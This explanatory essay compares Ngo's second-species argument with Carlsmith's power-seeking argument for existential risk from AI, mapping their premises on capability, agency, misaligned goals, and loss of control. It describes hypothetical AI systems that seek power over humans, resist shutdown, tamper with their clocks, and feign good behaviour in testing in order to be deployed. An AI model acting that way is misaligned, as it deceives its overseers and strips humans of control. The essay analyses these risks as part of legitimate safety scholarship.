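# How the Four-Premise Second-Species Argument Maps onto the Six-Premise Power-Seeking Argument

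## The two arguments as their authors state them

The second-species argument and the power-seeking argument both hold that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) poses an existential risk, meaning a risk of destroying humanity's long-term potential. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, set out the second-species argument in four premises in 2020. Joe Carlsmith, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, set out the power-seeking argument in six premises the following year. Both authors are concerned with AI agents, which are systems that pursue goals by making plans and carrying them out. They describe a future in which people build such systems, fail to give them the intended goals, and lose control of what happens next.

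Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, wrote that of the existing overall analyses, his was probably most similar to Ngo's. However, the two divide the reasoning into premises differently. Ngo's second premise includes the claim that AI systems will have large-scale goals, which is not among Carlsmith's six premises. Carlsmith also assigned a probability to each premise, which Ngo did not. Whether Carlsmith's result (about 5% by 2070, later raised to more than 10%) can also serve as an estimate for Ngo's argument depends on how the premises correspond. Philosophers still dispute the reasoning itself. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that it needs a strong version of the claim that agents with very different goals will tend to seek power, and that none of the leading defences establishes that version.

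### Where the two reports came from

In *AGI safety from first principles*, Ngo (2020) tried to make the most compelling case he could that artificial general intelligence (AGI) might pose an existential threat. He published the introduction on the AI Alignment Forum on 28 September 2020. By AGI he meant, loosely, AI that performs about as well as humans on a wide range of tasks, as he explained in a 2022 interview with Daniel Filan (Filan 2022, *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*).

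Ngo was dissatisfied with the arguments he had found. Early work seemed to him less relevant to modern machine learning, in which systems learn from data instead of following hand-written rules, and the more recent work was scattered and brief. He intended only to summarise other people's arguments, but his summary came to reflect more of his own views as it grew. It is roughly 15,000 words long and has six parts, one for each of the four premises plus a short opening and closing. He wrote it mainly for people who know the basics of machine learning, though he thought most of it would make sense to others.

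He had been a research engineer at DeepMind. In the conclusion of *AGI safety from first principles*, he wrote that he had recently left technical safety research for a PhD because he thought analysing the arguments was more valuable and more neglected. When Filan interviewed him, he was working on governance and forecasting at OpenAI. He has since resigned from OpenAI, according to the podcast Manifold.

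Carlsmith's report dates from April 2021. He announced it in *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* as part of an Open Philanthropy project called "Worldview Investigations", and added that it gave his personal views, not the institution's. Carlsmith first presents what he calls a backdrop picture, in which intelligent agency is an extremely powerful force for transforming the world, so building agents much more intelligent than humans is playing with fire. He then formulates a narrower argument about AI and assesses it premise by premise. He wrote that he mainly hoped to lay out the arguments in a way that would help people debate them, and that he cared less about any specific number.

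Neither author presented the basic worry as new. Rohin Shah, in the Alignment Newsletter, described Carlsmith's report as an investigation of the typical argument for existential risk from AI systems that work against humans. Carlsmith gave a talk in March 2022, which he published as *Video and Transcript of Presentation on Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI*. When a questioner asked for something for nontechnical readers, he suggested Ngo's report, among other introductions, as a shorter account of the case.

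### Ngo's four premises

Ngo argues that humans control the world more than any other species because their intelligence allows them to coordinate complex societies and use advanced technology. AIs will eventually surpass humans at the kinds of tasks humans use to keep and exert that control. If those AIs do not want to obey, humanity might become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth and lose the ability to create a valuable future.

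He found this plausible but thought it relied on vague concepts and intuitions. So in the introduction to *AGI safety from first principles* he replaced it with a more definite thesis: without a concerted effort to prevent it, there is a significant chance the following will happen.

- N1 (superhuman intelligence): humans will build AIs that are much more intelligent than humans.
- N2 (autonomous agency with large-scale goals): those AIs will be autonomous agents that pursue large-scale goals, meaning goals about outcomes that are far-reaching in space, in time or in the number of people they affect.
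- N3 (misaligned goals): those goals will aim at outcomes that are undesirable by human standards, and will trade off against human goals.
- N4 (loss of control): the development of such AIs would lead to them gaining control of humanity's future.

At the end of the report, Ngo restates each premise in different words and gives his reasons for it. "Much more intelligent" in N1 becomes much better than humans at using generalisable cognitive skills to understand the world. N2 now covers long-term as well as large-scale goals. Ngo expects AIs to have such goals because many training environments reinforce goal-directed behaviour, and because goals learned in training will sometimes generalise to a larger scope. He adds "by default" to N3 and supports it by observing that human desires are complex and nuanced, and that the existing tools for shaping an AI's goals are inadequate.

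N4 changes most. In its final form, the AIs would gain control through superhuman intelligence, technology and coordination, but Ngo makes this depend on how fast AI develops, how transparent the systems are, how tightly people constrain them during deployment (once they have left testing and have real influence in the world), and how well humans cooperate politically and economically. Carlsmith gives several of these factors their own premises or whole chapters.

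### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's premises are claims about what will happen by 2070. Each premise after C1 is conditional on the ones before it. C3, for example, is about how hard alignment will be if C1 and C2 are true.

- C1 (feasibility): it will become possible and financially feasible to build APS systems, which are AI systems with advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness.
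- C2 (incentives): there will be strong incentives to build and deploy APS systems.
- C3 (difficulty of alignment): one kind of APS system would not seek power in unintended ways, because of problems with its objectives, on any of the inputs it would meet if deployed. Another kind would, but is at least superficially attractive to deploy anyway. It will be much harder to build the well-behaved kind.
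- C4 (high-impact power-seeking): some deployed APS systems will meet inputs on which they seek power in unintended and high-impact ways, because of problems with their objectives. As a mark of high impact Carlsmith suggests more than $1 trillion of damage in total, in 2021 dollars.
- C5 (disempowerment): some of this power-seeking will scale, in aggregate, to the point of permanently disempowering nearly all of humanity.
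- C6 (catastrophe): this disempowerment will constitute an existential catastrophe.

C3, which is easy to misread, compares the difficulty of two engineering tasks. It could be true even if nobody ever deployed a dangerous system, because everybody chose the harder task or declined to build at all. C4 is the first premise in Carlsmith's sequence in which something goes wrong. The phrase "in aggregate" in C5 allows for many systems, none of them dominant, to disempower humanity between them.

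When Carlsmith returns to the premises at the end of his report to assign probabilities, he drops the words "and deploy" from C2, leaving only incentives to build APS systems. He instead discusses why people might deploy an unsafe system in his remarks on C3 and C4.

### The comparison with other species

Carlsmith also discusses the idea that gives Ngo's argument its name, but as background, outside the six premises. He cites Ngo there alongside the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who calls it the "gorilla problem". As Carlsmith describes it, humans control the fate of chimpanzees mainly because they are more intelligent, not because of, say, physical strength. Chimpanzees, if they had the choice, should therefore have been careful about building humans, and humans should be careful about building agents more intelligent than themselves.

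Carlsmith calls this suggestive but "far from airtight". He points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet the fate of mice never depended on chimpanzees, so greater intelligence is evidently not enough for control. He adds that human control over other species still has limits, and that intelligence may not be the best explanation of the control humans do have, even allowing for culture and accumulated technology. A single human without education or tools would plausibly fare worse than a chimpanzee in many environments.

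The mouse example counts against inferring control directly from greater intelligence, and the opening version of the second-species argument comes close to making that inference. The objection applies less to the four premises, because Ngo already explains human dominance through complex societies and technology, and the final form of N4 gives AIs superhuman coordination and technology as well as superhuman intelligence. He also writes in his conclusion that human success depended on a relentless drive to survive and thrive as well as on intelligence, which is one reason he needs N2. He does not specify the point at which an advantage in intelligence changes from the kind chimpanzees have over mice to the kind humans have over chimpanzees.

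Carlsmith regards a different disanalogy as more important. Chimpanzees did not deliberately steer the evolution of humans, whereas humans will control many aspects of how they build and empower AI. This bears directly on N3, because it gives people a means of preventing misaligned goals that chimpanzees lacked. Carlsmith notes that this control may still not be adequate, and he finds the parallels between evolution and machine learning somewhat sobering. Ngo also concedes that evolution and AI development are not fully analogous, but defends the comparison by arguing that humans are the best available example of generally intelligent agents.

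Carlsmith has nonetheless kept using the comparison. In the 2022 talk he described advanced AI as the invention of a new species. He also argued that a catastrophe need not involve one AI system conquering everybody else, because humans as a group now dominate chimpanzees even though no single human took over from them. A year later, in *Shorter version of report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he wrote that people are pouring resources into building "something akin to a second advanced species". In *Gentleness and the artificial Other*, an essay of January 2024, he called the second-species argument the most succinct argument for AI risk, while repeating that its logic is very far from airtight. There he also considered a similar comparison, with aliens on their way to Earth, and observed that with AI "we get to build the aliens".

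Ngo had borrowed an alien story from Russell for a more modest purpose: to address how seriously to take the second-species argument, which Ngo separates from how likely the argument is to be correct. In the story, a message from space says that aliens will land within the next century. People could doubt both that the message is genuine and that the aliens are hostile, and still agree that the landing would be a huge event that deserves a great deal of preparation.

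### Differences in form

The most visible difference is that Carlsmith sets a deadline of 2070, while Ngo gives no date. When Filan asked Ngo when AGI would arrive, he said that he had no strong views and largely deferred to a report by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, whose median he remembered as around 2045 or 2050. Carlsmith also drew on Cotra's work. He chose 2070 because he and many of his readers, or their children, should expect to live to see the claims confirmed or falsified. The deadline matters a good deal to his probability estimates, but he says that the main arguments do not require the systems to arrive within any particular period.

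Ngo ranks his premises by confidence but attaches no numbers to them. He is most confident in N1, then N4, N3 and N2, "in each case conditional on all the previous claims". So his premises form a chain much as Carlsmith's do, although he states them as four plain sentences. Carlsmith writes the conditions into the premises so that he can multiply the probabilities together. He also sees a danger in having six premises. The number is somewhat arbitrary, and a cautious person who refuses to be very confident in any one premise will get a lower product the more premises there are.

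Ngo and Carlsmith also make different assumptions about human effort. Ngo's thesis is about what has a significant chance of happening without a concerted effort to prevent it. Carlsmith forecasts what will happen given whatever people actually do, and his estimates already allow for regulation, public reaction to early accidents and progress in safety research. A reader could accept Ngo's thesis entirely and still give the power-seeking argument a low probability because they expect people to make that concerted effort.

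Carlsmith lists the ways his approach differs from the literature. He pays less attention than some writers to a very rapid jump in AI capabilities, to AI systems that repeatedly improve themselves, and to scenarios in which one actor comes to dominate the world. He focuses on power-seeking rather than on misalignment in general. He tries to answer objections raised since the early work and since machine learning became prominent. He avoids relying on "utility function maximization", which models an agent as scoring every possible outcome and acting to get the highest expected score. He also assigns probabilities to the premises of a complete argument.

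Carlsmith warns that not all of these differences apply to every earlier writer, and several of them hardly separate him from Ngo. Ngo also wrote with machine learning in mind and thought that existing frameworks for goal-directed agency do not help to predict what goals an AGI would have. In N4, the speed of AI development is one condition among several. Ngo does give more weight to recursive improvement, which he expects to be important in the transition from human-level AGI to superintelligence. The two differences that plainly separate them are the probabilities and the focus on power-seeking. Ngo's third premise is about goals that conflict with human ones, whereas C3 and C4 are about systems that seek power because of such goals.

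### How the premises can relate

A premise has a counterpart in the other argument if a premise there, or part of one, plays the same role in the reasoning. Two premises match if they make the same claim in different words, so that nobody could consistently accept one and reject the other.

Often one premise is stronger than its counterpart, meaning that it implies the counterpart but the counterpart does not imply it. For example, "humans will build such systems" is stronger than "humans will be able to build such systems". Under the same assumptions, the stronger claim cannot be more probable than the weaker one, so a probability for the weaker claim is only an upper limit on the probability of the stronger one.

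A premise may also correspond to several in the other argument, as when one author states in a single sentence what the other argues for in two steps. Finally, a premise may have no counterpart, even if the other author accepts the claim. He may take it for granted, or state it in the surrounding prose without making it a premise that readers can assess separately.

Judged by their wording alone, the premises pair off roughly as follows. The pairings are provisional, since most of them turn on definitions.

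| Ngo | Likely counterpart in Carlsmith | Likely relation |
|---|---|---|
| N1: superhuman intelligence | C1 and C2 | Spread over both; N1 is stronger, because it requires more capable systems and has humans actually build them |
| N2: autonomous agency with large-scale goals | The planning and strategic awareness in C1, with C2 | Spread over both; N2 is stronger on the scale of the goals |
| N3: misaligned goals | C3 and part of C4 | Spread over both; C3 is weaker, because it only compares difficulties |
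| N4: loss of control | Part of C4, and C5 | Near match with C5 |
| No premise; Ngo mentions the loss of a valuable future in his opening statement | C6 | No counterpart among N1 to N4 |

N4 and C5 have almost the same conclusion, but they are conditional on different things. N4 applies if AIs much more intelligent than humans already exist and have misaligned, large-scale goals. C5 applies if APS systems, which may be considerably less capable, have already sought power in ways that caused damage on the scale of a trillion dollars. Someone could therefore consistently think N4 very likely and C5 doubtful.

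## How capable and how agentic the AI systems must be

C1 requires less of AI systems than N1 and N2 do. Its advanced capability corresponds to N1, and its agentic planning and strategic awareness correspond to N2, but it has no counterpart to N2's large-scale goals.

### Intelligence and advanced capability

Ngo starts from DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg's definition of intelligence as the ability to do well on a broad range of cognitive tasks. He thinks this definition conflates understanding how to do a task with being motivated to use that understanding. He uses "intelligence" only for the understanding and leaves the motivation to N2. N1 can therefore be true of a system that pursues no goals.

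Ngo also distinguishes two ways for a system to come to perform well. In the task-based approach, designers optimise it for each task separately, as they did with programs that play Go or StarCraft. In the generalisation-based approach, the system acquires skills on some tasks and reuses them on new ones with little or no further training. His example is GPT-2, which OpenAI trained to predict the next word in a text, and which then beat earlier systems on other language tasks without training specific to them. He expects the task-based approach to go a long way where data is plentiful, as in driving and perhaps much of medicine and law. He doubts that it will produce a good chief executive, because a chief executive's decisions depend on the state of the company and much of the world, and there are too few chief executives to learn from. An AGI, in his sense, generalises well enough to reach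 human level even on jobs like that.

N1 requires AI well beyond human level. Ngo counts a system as superintelligent if it does better than all of humanity could if humanity coordinated globally, without help from other advanced AI. Because an AGI would be easy to copy, he expects superintelligence to take the form of many AGIs working together. He told Filan that this probably makes little difference to the alignment problem, since copies of an aligned system would also be aligned, but that it would affect how deployment plays out.

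In the same interview he called general intelligence a "pre-paradigmatic concept", meaning that people roughly know its shape but don't yet understand how it works. He still thought it made sense to speak of having more or less of it. He mentioned a parody paper on the impossibility of supersized machines, which argues that no machine could ever count as bigger than a human because size has several dimensions. Carlsmith defends his occasional use of "more intelligent" similarly, arguing that the quality of a house has many dimensions, but a mansion can still be better to live in than a shack.

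For C1, though, Carlsmith avoids the word. An AI system has advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans on some set of tasks that give significant power in today's world when done at an advanced level. His examples include scientific research, engineering, political and military strategy, hacking and persuasion. The system can consist of many smaller systems, but it has to automate the tasks more or less completely.

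Carlsmith's bar is lower than Ngo's because it compares systems with the best individual humans rather than with humanity as a whole, and because excellence at a few tasks is enough. Carlsmith is also interested in how well a system performs the tasks that matter for power, however it came to do so, while Ngo is interested in how well it can work out new tasks. Carlsmith complains that talk of "AGI" tends to confuse learning a task with performing it. A system trained only in hacking could have advanced capability but would be far from satisfying N1.

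Carlsmith deliberately set a low threshold because he wanted to pick out systems whose combined power-seeking would be worth taking seriously as a possible route to humanity's disempowerment. He wrote that he was erring on the side of a condition necessary for danger rather than sufficient for it. He had not yet heard of a good threshold that was both, and he doubted that one exists.

An AI system could be dangerous without being superintelligent. One that can break into computers and copy itself onto them could spread very widely, and one that is skilled in biology could design a new virus, even if both were bad at everything else. If C1 required superintelligence, it would exclude these systems, and no later premise could bring them back in. Including some harmless systems does less damage to the argument, because C4 and C5 still have to be true before anything terrible happens. But it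 makes C1 a weaker guide to how much danger readers are in, and Carlsmith asks them to remember, when they assign probabilities, that some APS systems might not be very threatening even in aggregate.

The threshold isn't strictly necessary either. Carlsmith accepts that systems below it might seek power in misaligned ways, and he lists this among the routes to catastrophe that his six premises leave out. The words "in today's world" are also a problem, because the tasks that give people power will change. For example, a system that could outperform every hacker of 2021 might fail against the defences of 2060.

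Carlsmith mentions a more precise threshold that he would favour, which is machines that can, unaided, perform roughly any task better and more cheaply than human workers. That would be much closer to N1. He chose not to adopt it because he thinks the danger could arrive sooner. But he concedes in a footnote that his backdrop picture of playing with fire, the part of his report that most resembles Ngo's argument, may need a fuller automation of human cognitive abilities than "advanced capability" implies. He was therefore aware that C1 sets a lower standard than the intuition behind it.

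### Agentic planning, strategic awareness and Ngo's six traits

Carlsmith says a system engages in agentic planning if it uses a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of its objectives. The model represents how actions lead to outcomes, and the system uses it to choose actions whose outcomes score well on some set of criteria. His standard examples are human, such as planning a trip from New York to San Francisco and then taking it, or working out the safest way to cut down a tree and then cutting it down. He contrasts these with pulling a hand away from a hot stove, which is more like a reflex.

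He doesn't require any particular algorithm inside the system. The system only has to fit this description closely enough that people can predict its behaviour by treating it as a planner. A thermostat doesn't meet this standard, and neither does a language model that writes an excellent business plan on request, unless the model chose its words to further some objective.

A planner has strategic awareness if it plans using models that are broad and accurate enough to represent the effects of gaining and keeping power over humans and the real-world environment. A rough test of those models is whether the planner could predict, about as well as a human could, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off. A system that knows a lot about power but doesn't use that knowledge to make choices lacks strategic awareness.

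Ngo discusses agency in "Goals and Agency", the third part of *AGI safety from first principles*, after turning down three existing accounts. One treats an agent as something that maximises expected utility, but people can describe practically any behaviour as maximising some utility function, so the description rules out almost nothing. The philosopher Daniel Dennett recommends treating a system as if it had goals whenever that helps to predict it, which Ngo thinks works only for someone who already knows what goals the system is likely to have. A definition by Evan Hubinger and colleagues requires the system to contain an explicitly represented objective, and Ngo asks what, if anything, a human brain explicitly represents. He suggests looking for six abilities instead:

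- Self-awareness: the system understands that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world.
- Planning: it considers a wide range of possible sequences of behaviour, including long ones.
- Consequentialism: it judges plans by the value of their outcomes.
- Scale: its choices are sensitive to effects over large distances and long periods.
- Coherence: it is internally unified behind the plan it judges best.
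- Flexibility: it adapts its plans when circumstances change.

Each of these is a matter of degree. Ngo offers the list as a starting point rather than a complete definition, to show how many ways a system can be less than fully agentic.

Planning and consequentialism together are almost the same as agentic planning. Self-awareness is part of strategic awareness, and N1 implies most of the rest, because a system that understands the world much better than humans do will presumably understand what power is good for. But N1 doesn't guarantee self-awareness. Ngo imagines an AGI trained on abstract, third-person data that ends up with a superb model of physics or language that doesn't include itself.

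C1 does not require coherence or flexibility. Carlsmith allows a planner's objectives to vary with its circumstances. The planner may plan in some situations and not in others, it may plan only to take a single action, and it need not learn anything new after training. Ngo would regard many such systems as less than fully agentic, but he told a reader of *AGI safety from first principles* that a system counts as a goal-directed agent if it scores highly on most of the criteria. He also said that it needs to keep the same goal for more than a few minutes, though not forever.

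Ngo and Carlsmith also differ in method. Ngo thinks people will have to examine the structure of a system's thinking to find out what it is trying to do. Carlsmith counts a system as a planner if treating it as one gives good predictions, which looks closer to Dennett's approach. This difference matters less in practice than it might, because neither of them relies on utility functions or explicit objectives, and both regard this part of the argument as shaky. Carlsmith says confusion about these abstractions is one of the most likely ways for arguments like his to mislead. Ngo worries that he has been too anthropomorphic about AI goals, although he can't see how to reason about generally intelligent systems without some anthropomorphism.

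### The claim about goals that C1 leaves out

C1's important omission is the scale of an agent's goals. Ngo needs this condition because power only helps an agent whose goals are large enough to benefit from it. He takes seriously the possibility that superintelligent AGIs will care less than humans do about large-scale outcomes, or will have goals about following rules, which power doesn't help much with.

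It is hard to say which goals are large-scale, because Ngo has described the condition in two ways. He explained in a comment that by "sensitive" he meant only that differences in long-term or large-scale outcomes sometimes change what the agent does now, a weak condition that anyone who pays into a pension meets. In another exchange under *AGI safety from first principles*, he described a much stronger condition. A reader had asked whether even an AI with a modest goal, such as settling a mathematical conjecture, would do better with more resources and so have a reason to seek them. Ngo answered that it depends on what the AI learned in training. He would call its goal large-scale if it had learned to solve mathematical problems by any means possible, but not if it had learned to solve them by thinking about them.

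Ngo then conceded that "large-scale" may be a bad word for the property he had in mind, because that property depends on how the agent thinks about the goal as well as on the goal itself. Suppose someone wants to put a cup on a table and discovers that this would first require world peace. They would give up and leave the cup where it is. Ngo thinks this has nothing to do with having safe values; the goal came with a context that no longer holds. He suggested that large-scale goals are goals with a mental tag to ignore context.

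A goal can be large because of what it is about, such as the future of the whole world, or because of how far the agent will go to achieve it, such as proving a theorem by any means. A person could think one kind likely and the other not. Another reader objected that the second kind belongs under agency, because an AI that seizes a galaxy's worth of computers to prove a theorem is considering bigger and more varied plans than one that just sits and thinks. The objection is fair, but accepting it would not bring N2 closer to C1, since Carlsmith allows for an APS system that plans strategically but never considers plans that involve seeking power.

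Ngo argues that AIs could develop large-scale goals even if no one trains them for such goals directly. Training environments are small and short compared with the real world, so the goals would have to generalise. He points out that some people spend their lives trying to change the world, although evolution never favoured humans who cared about the other side of the planet or the distant future. Similarly, an AI might carry its attitudes over from a simulation to the much larger real world. Or, if it was always rewarded in training for collecting resources, it might learn the goal of collecting as many as possible.

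Ngo gives several considerations on the other side in *AGI safety from first principles*. He argues that agency is a set of capabilities that systems have to develop in training, and that intelligence alone won't produce it. He cites Moravec's paradox, the observation that the skills humans find most complex are often the easiest for machines, and vice versa. If that holds here, scientific research may be easier to automate than goals and desires. He was also "pretty uncertain" whether AGIs would by default have goals that ignore context, and wrote that bounded goals seem more natural for tasks like managing a particular factory. The human example shows that goals can generalise this far, but it is much weaker evidence that they usually do, since most people are like the person with the cup most of the time.

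Carlsmith says he is not assuming that an APS system's objectives are long-term, simple or constant. But he returns to time horizons when he discusses how people might keep APS systems from seeking power. One option is to build myopic agents, which have short-term objectives. He writes that the most typically dangerous systems plan in pursuit of long-term objectives, because a longer horizon leaves more time to gain and use power and makes temporary disadvantages worth accepting. A myopic agent has less reason to try anything whose benefits would only come later, and is more likely to give up power once it has finished using it.

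He thinks myopia might well help, but he doesn't rely on it. A very capable system can do a lot of harm quickly, and it might find ways to tamper with its clock. Training on tasks with many sequential steps seems likely to produce longer-term objectives anyway, and people will want systems that can handle long-term projects.

How long-term an AI's goals are matters again in Carlsmith's account of deception. An AI may behave well in testing to get deployed, but only if it has "suitably long-term objectives", since otherwise it gains nothing from later deployment. The same condition applies to an AI that behaves well for years after deployment while waiting for a better opportunity. In his closing remarks on C3, he counts the need for such objectives as a reason deception may not be common, and under C4 he mentions limited time horizons as a reason the damage might stay small.

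Carlsmith therefore still addresses the question that Ngo answers in N2. He treats the time span of an agent's goals as one of many factors that make the later premises more or less likely, and a reader can accept C1 without settling what that time span is. The two discussions don't match exactly, because Carlsmith writes mainly about time and Ngo about size in general. An agent might have a worldwide goal with a short deadline, such as crashing every bank in the world within the hour, or a small goal that lasts a long time, such as keeping one garden tidy for a century.

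### Five test systems

The differences are easier to see in how each set of definitions classifies the five systems below, two of which Carlsmith discusses.

| System | Intelligent enough for N1? | Agentic enough for N2, with large-scale goals? | APS system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | No | No | No |
| Superhuman question-answerer | Possibly | Not if it only answers questions accurately | Depends on how it produces its answers |
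| Specialised systems that together do a chief executive's planning | No | Arguably | Yes, taken together |
| Expert hacking agent with short-lived goals | No | No | Yes |
| Superintelligence with goals for the whole world | Yes | Yes | Yes |

AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, counts as an agentic planner for Carlsmith because it uses a model of the game to choose its moves. However, its model covers only the game, so it has no strategic awareness, and being the best Go player in the world doesn't confer much power. It also fails N1 because it can't apply its skill to anything else. Ngo suspects that AlphaStar, a later DeepMind program that plays StarCraft, achieves its designers' objective without understanding that objective. Carlsmith leaves open whether AlphaStar plans. They may therefore disagree about how agentic game-playing programs are, but neither argument depends on this.

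Ngo needs both N1 and N2 because a system could be intelligent enough for N1 without being an agent. He can imagine language models improving until they answer questions whose answers no human knows, without acquiring any of the six traits. He compares such models to the human visual system, which does very useful cognitive work without trying to achieve anything.

Carlsmith says that a system that can only answer questions may still count as an agent. It might plan which information to gather or which line of reasoning to follow, and even plans for organising its own thinking can qualify as agentic planning. To be an APS system, it would also have to use an understanding of real-world power in making its plans. Two question-answerers could give identical answers in every test while only one of them was an APS system, so it would be hard to tell when C1 had come true. Ngo similarly distinguishes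 a system that is good at answering accurately from one that has the goal of helping its users understand the world. The second is more of an agent, and probably more useful.

Carlsmith gives a toy example of an AI chief executive made of several systems. One predicts how a plan would affect a company's long-term earnings, and another generates plans that the first expects to do well. A third predicts whether a panel of human judges would consider a plan legal and ethical, and a fourth breaks the plan into tasks for further systems. None of them is trying to run a company, but together they plan for it with strategic awareness because their designers assembled them to do so. If the whole outperforms the best human executives, it is an APS system. People could do some of the work, such as the ethical judging, and that might be a real check. But Carlsmith notes that if their part made no difference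 to what the system did, it might not matter whether a human or a machine performed it.

Ngo also allows a group to be an agent. He sees no reason why a single neural network must have all six traits, and he thinks a group of specialists could be much more agentic than any of its members. But this group fails N1, since beating the best executives at business strategy falls far short of outdoing humanity. Whether it meets N2 is less clear. Ngo writes in *AGI safety from first principles* that an AGI doing a chief executive's job would need to care about the worldwide consequences of its actions over years or decades, and that concern is certainly large-scale in content. Whether the group ignores context depends on whether the third system actually blocks the plans its judges would reject.

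The hacking agent is the clearest case of an APS system that satisfies neither N1 nor N2. Suppose it is better than any human at breaking into computers, and its only objective is to get, within an hour, into whichever machine its users name. Suppose it also understands what controlling computers would allow it to do, including to people who wanted to stop it. It meets all three of Carlsmith's conditions, but it need not be good at science or politics, and its goals are small and abandoned after an hour.

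A superintelligence with plans for the whole world meets both arguments' requirements for capability and agency. Ngo's argument is about this kind of system, and C1 covers it along with much weaker ones.

### What each author has to defend

If humans build systems that satisfy N1 and N2, then building them must be possible, and someone must be able to pay for it. Systems that understand the world better than all of humanity and plan towards large-scale goals will outperform the best humans at research or strategy, and will understand how power could help them reach those goals. N1 and N2 together therefore imply that APS systems are possible, and C1 follows if humans build them by 2070.

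The implication is only approximate, because Ngo's account of agency is loose. A system that scored highly on most of his traits but poorly on self-awareness might qualify as an agent for N2 without having strategic awareness. He also lets goals refer to rules as well as outcomes, and a strict rule-follower may not engage in agentic planning. These exceptions matter little in practice, because such agents are poor candidates for taking control of humanity's future, which is what N4 requires.

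C1 implies neither N1 nor N2. If the hacking agent were the most advanced AI in the world in 2070, C1 would be true, but N1 and N2 would both be false. C1 would also be true if people knew how to build a superintelligence but decided not to.

Ngo therefore has more to defend at the start. He supports N1 by pointing to the limits of the human brain. Transistors pass signals about four million times faster than neurons, and a neural network could be several orders of magnitude larger than a brain. AGIs could also learn from each other and improve the training of their successors. In the interview with Filan, he imagined 10,000 of the best scientists and technologists thinking 1,000 times faster than they do now, and asked what they could do with the equivalent of 500 or 1,000 years. He admitted that they would find it harder to engage with the outside world, which would limit them if progress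 depends on slow experiments.

Ngo is nevertheless most confident in N1, so by his own account its strength does little to weaken his argument. N2, in which he is least confident, weakens it more. Someone who doubts that AIs will have large-scale goals can reject his argument at N2, but can still accept C1 and go on to consider whether AIs with more modest goals might be dangerous.

Carlsmith's lower capability threshold leaves him more to argue later. He acknowledges that outperforming the best individual workers does not imply outperforming the best groups of people equipped with the best technology. By C5, he has to explain how systems that may be only excellent specialists could permanently disempower nearly everyone. Short-lived goals make this harder, because an agent that gives up its power after an hour won't hold it permanently. Ngo can skip most of this explanation because the superintelligence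 in N1 is, by definition, more capable than a united humanity. He still has some explaining to do, because his definition compares the superintelligence with humans who have no other advanced AI to help them, and real humans might have a lot of such help.

C1 only sets a minimum, however. Carlsmith expects strong incentives to keep making the most advanced systems more capable, so the APS systems that matter for C5 could be far above the threshold, and many of them could cause damage together. That is a reasonable answer, but it means that C5 may rely on something like N1 without a separate premise stating it. Two people could give C5 the same probability while one imagined a million expert hackers and the other a superintelligence.

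## Misaligned goals and power-seeking

N3 and C3 could each be true without the other. N3 is a claim about the goals AI systems will have, whereas C3 is only the claim that safe APS systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to deploy.

Suppose researchers discover a reliable way to give AI systems the goals their designers intend, and it adds only a few weeks to each project. Several companies are racing to release the first superintelligence, so they skip it, and their systems end up with large-scale goals that conflict with human ones. N3 is then true, but C3 is false, because safe systems would have been only slightly harder to build.

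Now suppose a safe system takes ten years longer to build than one that only seems safe. Then C3 is true. But if governments agree to wait the ten years, the systems people eventually build will have the intended goals, and N3 will be false. If everyone abandons the project instead, there will be no such systems for N3 to describe. Carlsmith makes a similar point about planes. If engineers couldn't build planes that reliably stay in the air, he would expect people not to fly, rather than to keep dying in crashes.

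The story of the hurried companies falls outside Carlsmith's six premises because he makes C4, C5 and C6 conditional on C3. He accepts that power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe without all six being true, so he calls estimates based on them lower bounds. But Ngo's argument covers the story, because he asks what might happen without a concerted effort to prevent it.

In the conclusion of *AGI safety from first principles*, Ngo adds "by default" to N3, which brings it somewhat closer to C3. N3 can then be true even if people wait ten years and succeed in aligning the goals, because the goals would have been misaligned without that effort. But N3 still doesn't imply C3, because a bad default can be easy to change, just as a new phone has no passcode by default but setting one takes a minute.

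### What Carlsmith means by "aligned"

Carlsmith focuses on getting AI systems to behave as their designers intend, rather than on the broader problem of making AI's effects on the world good. He leaves "intend" vague, but assumes that designers generally don't intend their systems to lie, steal money, harm people or resist a properly authorized shutdown.

Misaligned behaviour is unintended behaviour that comes from a problem with the system's objectives. If an AI system tries to make money on the stock market but loses money because it misjudged a share price, its behaviour is unintended but not misaligned. Carlsmith compares this to an employee who gives a bad presentation. Misaligned behaviour is more like an employee stealing from the company, which takes competence.

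He admits that he has no rigorous way to separate problems with objectives from other problems. If designers think their system will probably seek power and deploy it anyway, he still counts the power-seeking as unintended, and he concedes that this isn't particularly principled. But his argument needs some such rule, because otherwise a system whose designers expected it to seek power would not count as misaligned when it did.

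Because Carlsmith measures alignment against the designer's intentions, a fully aligned system can still be terrible for everyone else. In one of his examples, Bob wants as many paperclips as possible and builds Fred, who wants the same. Fred is fully aligned with Bob as long as he keeps trying to maximise paperclips, even if this kills Bob. N3 is about goals that are undesirable by human standards, as Fred's are. Read literally, it therefore covers systems that do what a malicious or foolish designer wanted, which C3 and C4 exclude.

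A system is fully aligned if it wouldn't behave in misaligned ways on any input compatible with the basic physical conditions of the universe. Carlsmith includes very unlikely inputs, such as news that a nuclear bomb, an asteroid and a lightning bolt had all hit the same bridge in Indiana in the same millisecond, but excludes news that the laws of physics had changed. An input is information that reaches the system through the channels its designers intended. Rewriting the system's internal workings doesn't count as an input, so a fully aligned system need not stay aligned if someone does this, just as a loyal soldier need not stay loyal after brain surgery.

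Full alignment is less demanding in other ways. The system doesn't have to stay safe if it suddenly becomes all-powerful, and it doesn't have to share its designers' values. Carlsmith sees no reason, for example, why a house-cleaning robot should know its owner's politics. When the system meets something its designers didn't plan for, it could just shut down or ask a person for guidance.

A system is practically aligned if it doesn't behave in misaligned ways on the inputs it will actually receive. Practical alignment depends on the system's surroundings as well as the system itself, so people can sometimes achieve it by controlling the inputs. Full alignment is more reliable because it doesn't depend on anyone predicting or controlling them. But Carlsmith says practical alignment is what people ultimately care about.

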